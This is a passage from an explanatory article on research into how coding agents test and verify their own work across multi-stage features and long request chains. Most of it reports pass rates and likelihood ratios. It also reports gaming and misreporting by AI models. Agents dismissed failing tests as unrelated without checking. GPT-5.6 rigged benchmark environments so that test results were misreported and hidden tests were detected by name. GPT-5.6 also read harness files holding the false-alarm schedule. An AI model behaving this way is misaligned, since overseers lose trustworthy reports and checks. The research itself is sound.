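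The researchers divided each feature into 2 to 10 stages, 263 in total. In one example, the first stage adds a function that starts a run and returns its identifier, the second adds one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third adds support for files as input. The agent receives one specification at a time. Each specification describes the new behaviour and gives the function names and error messages that other code will rely on. In a typical stage, the original developers changed about 430 lines of code, not counting tests.

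### The stage check and the whole-feature check

When an agent finishes a stage, the harness runs a stage check of two sets of held-out tests. One set covers the new behaviour, and its tests fail on the developers' code from before the stage and pass on their code from after it. The other set covers existing behaviour and passes on both versions. The agent's code has to pass both sets.

The agent never receives the result. It keeps its code, right or wrong, and gets the next specification. If its first function returns the wrong identifier, the agent will build the waiting function on that mistake unless it finds the mistake itself.

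After the last stage, a whole-feature check tests the final code for everything the feature should do. Across the ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed the stage check, but only 28.5% of finished features passed the whole-feature check. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with rates of 83.6% and 49.3% respectively, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, with 52.1% and 17.8%.

When all earlier stages had passed, the next one passed about 70% of the time, with no downward trend in later stages, so the decline does not mean that the agents became worse at programming as the features grew. At these rates, an agent would pass all three stages of a three-stage feature about 31% of the time (0.627 × 0.701²). On features with five or more stages, 1.5% of runs succeeded.

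Checking only the last stage would have missed many failures. Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage's check, 69 failed the whole-feature check. The published counts imply that 68 of the 273 had failed an earlier stage, and that only 10 of those 68 passed the whole-feature check. Of the 205 runs that passed every stage, 194 passed the whole-feature check.

With only 73 features, the order of the agents is less certain than the overall decline. Tencent's own Hunyuan 4 Preview came third, completing 34.2% of the features, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 23.3% to 45.2%. Nine agents ran in Claude Code and one in Codex, so the scores also partly reflect how well each model works with its harness.

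### How much a pass should change one's belief

In 73.8% of the stages, the last test command the agent ran passed. That command could include the project's existing tests as well as the agent's new ones. Wang and colleagues also checked the code against held-out tests of the new behaviour. The code passed these in 52.7% of the stages with a passing self-test, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

For 1,000 stages, these percentages give the following numbers:

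| Result of the agent's last test | Correct stages | Wrong stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 389 | 349 | 738 |
| Failed, unclear or no test | 115 | 147 | 262 |
| All | 504 | 496 | 1,000 |

The self-test passed in 389 of the 504 correct stages (about 77%) and in 349 of the 496 wrong ones (about 70%). These rates are a and b, respectively, in the formula for the wrong share.

Medical researchers use a likelihood ratio to describe how much a test result should change a diagnosis. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines it as the probability of the result in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who don't. For the self-tests, the probability of a pass was 0.77 when the stage was correct and 0.70 when it wasn't, a ratio of about 1.1. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that a stage was correct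 were 504 to 496, or 1.02, before the test and 1.11 after a pass, so a pass raised the probability from 50.4% to 52.7%.

A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass gave no information about whether the stage was correct. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* classes ratios between 1 and 2 as a minimal increase, while Deeks and Altman treat ratios above 10 as strong evidence in most circumstances. A self-test with a ratio of 10 might pass 77% of correct stages but only 7.7% of wrong ones. A pass would then raise the probability that the stage is correct from 50% to 91%. The check used in the bill-splitter calculations accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so its ratio is 4.75 and a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

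Reducing false rejections would help very little. If every correct stage passed but 70% of the wrong ones still passed, a correct stage would be only 1.4 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. To be useful, the agents' tests would have to reject far more of the wrong code.

A passing self-test was still a weak predictor when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, where 52.9% were correct after a pass and 47.9% after a failure. The weak result therefore does not come from mixing easy and hard work. Better agents also do not necessarily write more informative tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct in 68.6% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test and 68.1% of those that ended with a failing one.

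The figures depend on labels from three models, Hunyuan 4 Preview and two others. Each model read the agents' logs and recorded the last test result, and the majority answer became the label. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 163 of 179 stages (91%). If 9% of the labels were wrong at random, the true pass rates would be about 83% for correct stages and 75% for wrong ones, and the ratio would still be 1.1.

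### Why wrong code so often ended with a pass

Because an agent usually repairs its code until its tests pass, the faults that remain are mostly ones its tests can't detect. Fixing the earlier failures may have improved the code a great deal. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 means the final pass is weak evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't measure how much testing helped the agent.

Some tests also have nothing to do with the fault. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of an agent that has to repair how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent's test passes, but it checks only that the output is text, so it would have passed before the repair too.

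The researchers reran each of an agent's tests on the original faulty code and on the developers' repair. A useful test fails on the faulty code and passes on the repair. Across 110 bug-fixing tasks, 46.0% of the passing tests that they could compare did not distinguish the two versions. In nearly a quarter of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a repair supported only by such tests. Telling agents when a test also passed on the faulty code made these submissions less common, but had no detectable effect on how many bugs they fixed.

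Rerunning tests on the old code is less informative for a new feature, because any test that calls a function missing from the old code will fail, even if the test expects the wrong result.

A passing test was also an imperfect guide on single tasks. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fixed one reported issue at a time and often ran the project's own tests. When those tests passed, hidden tests still failed in about 30% of runs. With one of the harnesses, about 30% of the main model's runs never contained a correct repair, so a pass may not have improved the odds of a correct repair by much there either. That model ran 18 more commands on average after its first pass, but in 80% to 87% of cases it submitted the same code it already had.

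The amount of testing is no better as a sign of quality. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. An agent that is struggling with an issue has more reason to keep testing.

### After an earlier stage failed

In FeatureArc, the result of the previous stage was a much better guide than the self-test:

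| Previous stage's check | Correct, all stages | Correct when the self-test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A team without held-out tests cannot use this guide, because it doesn't know which stages failed. It sees only that its self-tests passed. Of those passes, 713 came after a failed stage, and the code was wrong in three out of four of them. So few stages are correct after a failure that even a self-test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would leave about a quarter of the accepted stages wrong.

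Differences in feature difficulty could explain part of the gap between the rows, but a gap remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage. There, 72.6% were correct after passing the previous stage, compared with 29.0% after failing it. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, which may explain some of the remaining gap, but the gap also appeared within each agent's own results.

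Judging from the logs, a more direct cause was probably earlier mistakes left in the code. An earlier mistake contributed to the failure in 72.9% of the later stages that failed, and was the whole cause in 47.1%. The agents broke working behaviour much less often. Of the runs in which the new behaviour was correct at every stage, 7.3% failed the tests of that behaviour at the end.

After a failed stage, the agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. It noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Agents also hardly changed how they worked after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, regardless of whether the previous stage had failed. The agents received no outside message prompting them to look back, and they had usually seen their own tests pass.

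Models labelled the logs based only on what an agent wrote or did, so an agent that suspected an error without mentioning it would count as not having noticed it. The researcher who checked the labels agreed with them in 56 of 60 stages. Even if the agent had noticed the error in the other four, about 88% of errors would still have gone unnoticed.

### Failing tests that agents dismissed

In 367 stages, the agent stopped even though its last test had failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), it claimed that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 cases.

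Some of the dismissals were probably justified, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test were correct. The other 201 or so were wrong. Even if those include all 46 stages in which the agent dismissed no failure, at least 155 of the 321 dismissals happened in stages where the new behaviour was wrong. The failing test may have concerned a different fault, but the agent had a reason to investigate and usually didn't.

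Running the test on the stage's starting code can also give false reassurance. Suppose the function from the first stage returns the wrong identifier, and a test reveals this in the second stage. The test also fails on the code from the start of the second stage, so the agent can truthfully report that the failure already existed, even though the agent caused it one stage earlier. To find out whether the fault predates its own work, the agent would have to test the code from before the first stage, if the function existed then.

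Agents in other experiments have also stopped with known failures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses longer chains of requests. At least 43 of 300 misses there involved a test that appeared by name in the agent's own output, where its most recent result was a failure.

### Tests for every requirement

In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification. Of these stages, 54.9% were correct, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some of the criteria. Full coverage was therefore a better sign of correctness than a pass. But 45% of the stages with full coverage were still wrong, so omitted requirements do not fully explain why the agents' tests missed errors.

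A test can exercise a requirement and still expect the wrong result, as the bill-splitter's self-test did. To separate such errors from those inherited from earlier stages, Wang and colleagues looked at first stages and stages whose predecessor had passed. They found 239 stages in which the agent's checks covered every criterion and the last self-test passed, but the code failed the held-out tests. In 54.4% of these, the agent had used wrong logic or misread the specification. In another 24.3%, it had missed a case or implemented only part of the behaviour.

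One of the researchers then took a random sample of 60 such stages and traced the first expectation that the code failed to meet:

| Where the expectation came from | Stages |
|---|---|
| Stated in the current or an earlier specification | 34 |
| Implied by the specifications | 12 |
| Implied by the project's existing code | 14 |
| No visible basis | 0 |

In more than half of the 60 sampled stages, the agent had the correct requirement in writing, wrote a test aimed at it, and still accepted code that broke it. Given that sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 44% and 68%.

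Some mistakes were simply wrong names. Suppose the specification requires a function named `runAndWait`, but the agent names it `runUntilDone` and uses that name in its own tests. The self-tests pass, but the held-out tests cannot compile. Mismatched names or types and similar problems at the boundary with other code caused about 140 of the 1,304 wrong stages. Of the missing names, 44.1% appeared in the current specification and 30.5% in an earlier one.

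### Requirements that were only implied

In 26 of the 60 sampled stages, no specification stated the requirement explicitly. The agent may therefore have done what it was told, and the held-out tests may have required too much, as many tests in SWE-bench Verified did. FeatureArc has a similar risk because a model wrote its specifications from the developers' code and tests and could have left something out.

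The researchers tried to remove such cases. They started with 100 candidate features and dropped five because the whole-feature tests required unspecified behaviour and two for other defects. A manual review reduced the set to 73. They also checked the 60 stages and found a visible basis for every expectation. But one person made those judgments, and whether existing code implies a requirement is partly a matter of opinion. If every similar function in a project rejects negative amounts, most programmers would expect a new one to do the same, but an unusual convention in a single file is a weaker basis for a requirement.

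Agents are known to have trouble with unstated requirements. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 software changes that had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. On average, agents completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but avoided the defect as well in only 14.8%. When told about the defect, they succeeded 91.2% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because the original developers had missed these defects too. The agents in FeatureArc had an easier task because they could read the specifications or code that implied the requirements.

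The objection affects the number of correct stages much more than the value of a passing self-test. If 26 of every 60 wrong stages failed only because of an implied requirement, and all of these were counted as correct, about 72% of all stages would be correct, compared with 73% of those with a passing self-test. Counting these failures as correct only when the self-test had passed would favor the self-test more, but the likelihood ratio would rise only to 1.4, which is still a minimal increase.

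## Twenty requests in a row with no outside check

FeatureArc's features had fewer than four stages on average, but a team that leaves its software to agents will keep asking for changes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, published in November 2026 by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon, tests ten agents on 20 requests in a row on the same project. The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 such chains from 140 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results. The agent's changes stay in the code, but each request starts a new conversation, so the agent has no memory of making them.

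*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Amazon benchmark, counts how many of 100 successive change requests an agent can handle and stops at the first failure. BOBA-Bench continues after a failure, so it also shows how an unnoticed mistake affects the work built on it.

### Turning a project's history into requests

Cuadron and Gupta searched each project's history for changes that edited both the program and its tests. They kept a change as a request only if the new tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' new code. The median request corresponds to 73 changed lines, far fewer than a typical stage in FeatureArc.

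A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, wrote the specification for each request. It received the new tests, the developers' notes and any linked discussions, but not the developers' code. Its instructions were to describe exactly the behaviour the tests check, name the functions they call, and never mention the tests.

If a specification omits something the tests require, an agent can follow it correctly and still fail. To look for such gaps, the researchers had two models attempt the requests without seeing the tests. These models solved 78% of the specifications that ended up in the benchmark, and both failed on 20% in 16 attempts. Three models from different companies then read every specification next to its hidden tests, and a specification stayed only if all three accepted the same wording. They accepted about three quarters without changes, and models rewrote most of the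 rest. But a reader who has seen the tests may not notice that a sentence would be ambiguous without them. No person has reviewed the specifications yet, although the researchers have prepared a review of 80 requests.

One step in building the benchmark was itself a repair loop, and it sometimes converged on wrong results. In 172 of 397 candidate chains, the developers' own code did not pass the hidden tests in the prepared environment, which holds the project and the other software it needs. GPT-5.6 repaired these environments and got the developers' code to pass in 167 cases. An audit then found that some of the repaired environments were rigged. Some reported passing tests as failures, so that a new test seemed to fail on the old code as required. Others detected hidden tests by name. This was possible because the acceptance check ran inside the environment it was testing, so a repair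 could alter the check. The researchers dropped all 32 suspect environments and moved the check to a separate container.

### From 95% of requests to half of the chains

The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. After 20 requests in a row, the final code passed every hidden test in 51% of attempts, averaged over the ten agents. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 66.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst with 39.2%. In 39% of attempts, the agent got through all 20 requests without failing a request's own tests or breaking something that had worked.

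Small failure rates compound over a chain of requests. In chains with no failure so far, the next request failed about 4.6% of the time. At that rate, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.954^20, or about 39%, which matches the measured share of chains without a failure. For every agent, the failure rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five. At 4.6%, fewer than 1% of chains would get through 100 requests without a failure. For 90% of 20-request chains to have no failures, an agent could fail at most about one request in 200.

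More chains passed the final check (51%) than stayed free of failures throughout (39%), because agents sometimes repaired an earlier mistake. But most mistakes remained, and only 27% of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point during the first attempts passed again later.

The paper reports several success rates for single requests, and they differ a great deal because they count different things:

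| Requests counted | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The next request on the developers' own code | The required tests pass | 93%–97%, depending on the agent |
| Requests in chains with no failure so far | Nothing new fails | 94%–97%, depending on the agent |
| All requests in all chains | Nothing new fails | 91.4% overall |
| All requests in all chains | Nothing new fails and no earlier failure remains | 66%–84%, depending on the agent |

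Suppose an agent fails the third request, never repairs it, and does everything else correctly. Its success rate is 95% (19 of 20 requests) if only new failures count, but 10% (the first two requests) if earlier failures count too. The lowest rates in the table therefore do not mean that agents got a quarter of their new work wrong.

Some failures probably occurred because a hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. A model judge reran 1,733 doubtful cases and attributed 795 of them, or 17% of all 4,787 failures, to such tests. If the same share applied to first failures, the failure rate would drop from 4.6% to about 3.8%, and the share of chains with no failures would rise from 39% to 46%. The 17% is rough, since two model judges gave the same cause for a failure only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison. Another model or another attempt passed nearly all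 of the failed requests, so the tests were possible to pass, but a program can pass an unfair test by luck. The tests also miss faults in behaviour they do not cover, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

The agents tended to fail in the same places. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed 44 of the chains and all ten completed 46. If their failures had been independent, we would expect fewer than one chain of each kind. When two agents both failed a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. Difficult requests and unfair tests would each cause this pattern.

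The projects are also small, with a median of about 420 lines of code when their first chain begins. Nearly all the changes are older than the models, and three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word from memory. These models did not complete measurably more chains on the projects they had memorized, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out an advantage.

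### Breaking their own earlier work

In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before, usually a feature it had added itself. In 38.5%, every test of the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so a verifier that checks only the latest request would have missed these failures.

The researchers trace one such case in a library for command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are markers that a programmer places above a function. Two of them had to turn the function into a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 was for a way to combine the decorators on one function. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked for older behaviour to preserve and found that the decorators came from the latest change. That change was its own work on request 8, but it concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve".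 It rewrote the two decorators so that they no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

A mistaken test can lead an agent to break correct code, as happened in another project. Request 2 had removed a colon from an output format, but the visible tests still required it because the updated versions were hidden. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 noticed that two visible tests were failing and put the colon back. All 87 visible tests then passed, but the format was now wrong. The benchmark's secrecy helped cause this error, since in ordinary development somebody would probably have updated the visible tests along with the format.

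The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was weak evidence that a submission would pass the hidden check. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed it, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, slightly below FeatureArc's 1.1.

### Who wrote the code and whether anyone checked it

Agents might struggle in long chains because code written by agents is hard to extend, or because it contains mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

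In a test of the effect of authorship, each model received the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and one by the model itself. For its own version, the model had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged only one percentage point lower on the model's own code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. The comparison had to exclude projects in which the model never produced passing code, which were 40 to 64 of the 140 depending on the model, so the result may be too favourable to agent-written code.

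To test the effect of an unnoticed mistake, they let agents continue after a request that had failed its hidden tests. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, not the ones it inherited. Because requests that follow a mistake may simply be harder, they also had three of the models attempt the same requests on the developers' correct code:

| Model | Failures after a verified request | Failures after an unnoticed mistake | Same requests on the developers' code |
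|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Harder requests account for a large part of the increase for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The remaining difference, between the last two columns, is 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. Only Fable 5's difference could plausibly be due to chance. An unnoticed mistake therefore harms later work, though less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

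The odds that the next request would fail roughly doubled with each additional mistake in the code, although the chains with many mistakes were also the harder ones. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code did not help unless someone told the agent that something was wrong.

### Models as reviewers

A second model could provide that warning by reviewing each change. To test this, the researchers collected 109 wrong programs from each of the ten models and paired each program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers did not have the hidden tests, but they could write and run their own, using up to 60 model calls per review.

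The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling correct programs from wrong ones, accepting 92% of the correct programs and 77% of the wrong ones. If 5% of the changes it receives were wrong and it accepted changes at these rates, 4.2% of the changes it accepted would still be wrong.

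Several models judged their own programs more leniently, even though they weren't told which ones were theirs. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs but 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of the others'. A reviewer that had not written the code would have caught more errors, but the GPT models also rejected correct programs more often when another model had written them.

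The reviewers did poorly even though their own tests ran and exercised the program in 94% to 98% of reviews. The best reviewer's tests failed on the incorrect program and passed on its correct counterpart in only 13% of pairs.

Reviewers did better in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 fixes to Django, a Python framework for building websites, at three levels of effort. All the fixes had passed the original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stronger set of tests. The reviewers, which could run code, accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong fixes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and the effort.

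Opus 5.5 at high effort was the most accurate reviewer. If one in six incoming fixes were wrong, its review would cut the wrong share almost in half, to about 9% of the fixes it accepted. Its true accuracy may be higher, because a model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the reported issue did not require what the failing test checks. Some apparent false acceptances may therefore have been correct verdicts. Asking the same reviewer again would probably add little, because none of 20 repeated reviews changed its verdict.

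*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well weaker models could review if they had better evidence. In one of its examples, a fix to Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The code checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`. In Python, the number 1 equals True, so the code also accepted 1. A reader can easily miss this error, but running the program with the value 1 reveals it at once.

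When the researchers gave six models the results of the official tests, two of the models judged all 122 submissions in the final evaluation correctly, but another rejected nearly half of the correct submissions. The same tests had determined which submissions counted as correct, so the experiment shows that a weak model can usually interpret reliable test results, not that it can judge submissions without them.

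For a more realistic trial, a model wrote a new test for each issue, and the researchers kept the test only if it failed on the unrepaired code. Submissions that failed such a test were wrong 82% of the time. Those that passed were correct only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for all submissions. When the tests were inconclusive, a small model decided. The system caught 76% of the wrong submissions but also rejected 66% of the correct ones. Running the software can therefore improve a review when it exposes a failure, but passing a model-written test is weak evidence that a submission is correct.

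### Why most suites can be wrong when most tests are right

Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write complete test suites from the specification alone and ran them on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. On wrong programs, the suites failed 13% to 84% of the time, but these shares are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

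These results seem to conflict with Sion and April's finding that about 1% to 2% of a verifier's tests were mistaken. But correct code has to pass every test in a suite. If 2% of tests are mistaken and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a suite of 50 contains none is 0.98^50, or about 36%. So about 64% of such suites would contain at least one mistaken test:

| Tests in the suite | 1% of tests mistaken | 2% of tests mistaken |
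|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

Correct code would pass 30% to 56% of 50-test suites if 1.2% to 2.4% of the tests were wrong. Both findings can therefore be true, although the suites in the two studies covered different software.

Mistakes in a test suite are often not independent. If a model misreads one sentence and writes five tests from it, all five will be wrong. If 2% of tests were wrong, but always in groups of five, only about 18% of 50-test suites would contain a mistake.

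*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares the expected outputs in tests written by two small models with the answers that a group of accepted programs agreed on. Between 28% and 59% of the expected outputs matched, but only 3% to 12% of the test suites matched on every test.

A longer test suite finds more faults but is also more likely to reject correct code. A team that blocks a release whenever any test fails should therefore check how often whole suites reject correct code.

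### One message after each failure

The researchers then tested how much an agent gains from a single piece of outside information. Whenever the hidden tests for any request so far were failing, they told the agent that verification had failed, but not what was wrong. The agent had one chance to repair the code, in a new conversation, before the next request. There was no repair attempt after the twentieth request.

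The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for seven of the ten agents it was unlikely to be due to chance. Of the tests that began failing after a request, 28% to 60% passed after the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without the message.

The message came from the same hidden tests that measured the result. Those tests were therefore part of the loop, so the 41% of chains that still failed is not an independent measure of the remaining errors. The bare message gave the agents little information, so they could hardly have tailored their repairs to the tests, but a fresh set of tests might have found more faults. The message also always reported the test results correctly, and a team without such tests would probably gain less.

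Repairs damaged other parts of the software, so the share of chains in which an agent broke working behaviour at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent with no memory of writing the code must work out what the code does and what is wrong with it, and can break something else while making the repair. The repairs also required 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain.

In a related experiment with five models, the agent received the message in the same conversation where it made the mistake. It repaired 29% to 45% of its failed requests in one round. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as after a request that had been right from the start, and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful repair. The repaired mistakes were probably the easier ones, but this still suggests that a mistake does no lasting harm if the agent fixes it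 before building on it.

Naming the failing tests helped considerably more than repeating the bare message. These are the shares of failed requests that two models repaired in a continuing conversation:

| Feedback | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message, 1 round | 30% | 31% |
| Bare message, 2 rounds | 38% | 42% |
| Bare message, 4 rounds | 48% | 53% |
| Bare message, 8 rounds | 54% | 59% |
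| Names of the failing tests, 1 round | 46% | 47% |

After the fourth round, no round added more than about 2 points. One round with the names achieved about as much as three rounds without them. The names made a larger difference when the repair took place in a new conversation, where Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its failed requests with the names, 17% with one bare message and 29% with four such messages.

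When Opus 5.5 had the test names, it changed more code, so its repairs broke a passing test 12% of the time, compared with 7% after a bare message. A name such as `test_argument_decorator` also reveals part of what the hidden test checks. As with StrongDM's scenarios, the agent can then repair the tested case and leave similar ones broken.

### When the warning is false

Real verifiers also reject correct work, so the researchers added false alarms. On 100 chains, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra received the message after every real failure and also after a random share of correct submissions. Each agent kept one conversation for the whole chain, and a chain counted as complete only if every request passed, after a repair if necessary:

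| Feedback | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Correct messages only | 60% | 64% |
| 10% of correct submissions rejected | 58% | 64% |
| 50% of correct submissions rejected | 47% | 53% |

Occasionally rejecting correct code did little damage. The agents usually changed the code in response, but the changed code still passed about 97% of the time. Over 20 requests the damage added up, and when half of the correct submissions were rejected, most of the benefit disappeared. Unnecessary repairs then used about a third of all model calls.

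False alarms are riskier when the agent repairs its work in a new conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, between 3.5% and 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs broke a passing test in the results available for five models. The average was below 2% when the agent continued the same conversation.

The researchers had to run the main false-alarm experiment twice. In the first run, the harness stored its schedule of false alarms in files that the agents could open. GPT-5.6 read at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts. It also resubmitted its work unchanged after 11% of the false alarms, compared with 1.4% after the researchers moved the files out of reach.

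The false alarms in this experiment were random and did not describe any fault, so they could not steer an agent towards a particular wrong behaviour as a mistaken test can. False alarms may also be more frequent in practice. A verifier that rejected code whenever its own test suite failed would reject 44% to 70% of correct submissions if its suites were like those the four models wrote from the specifications.
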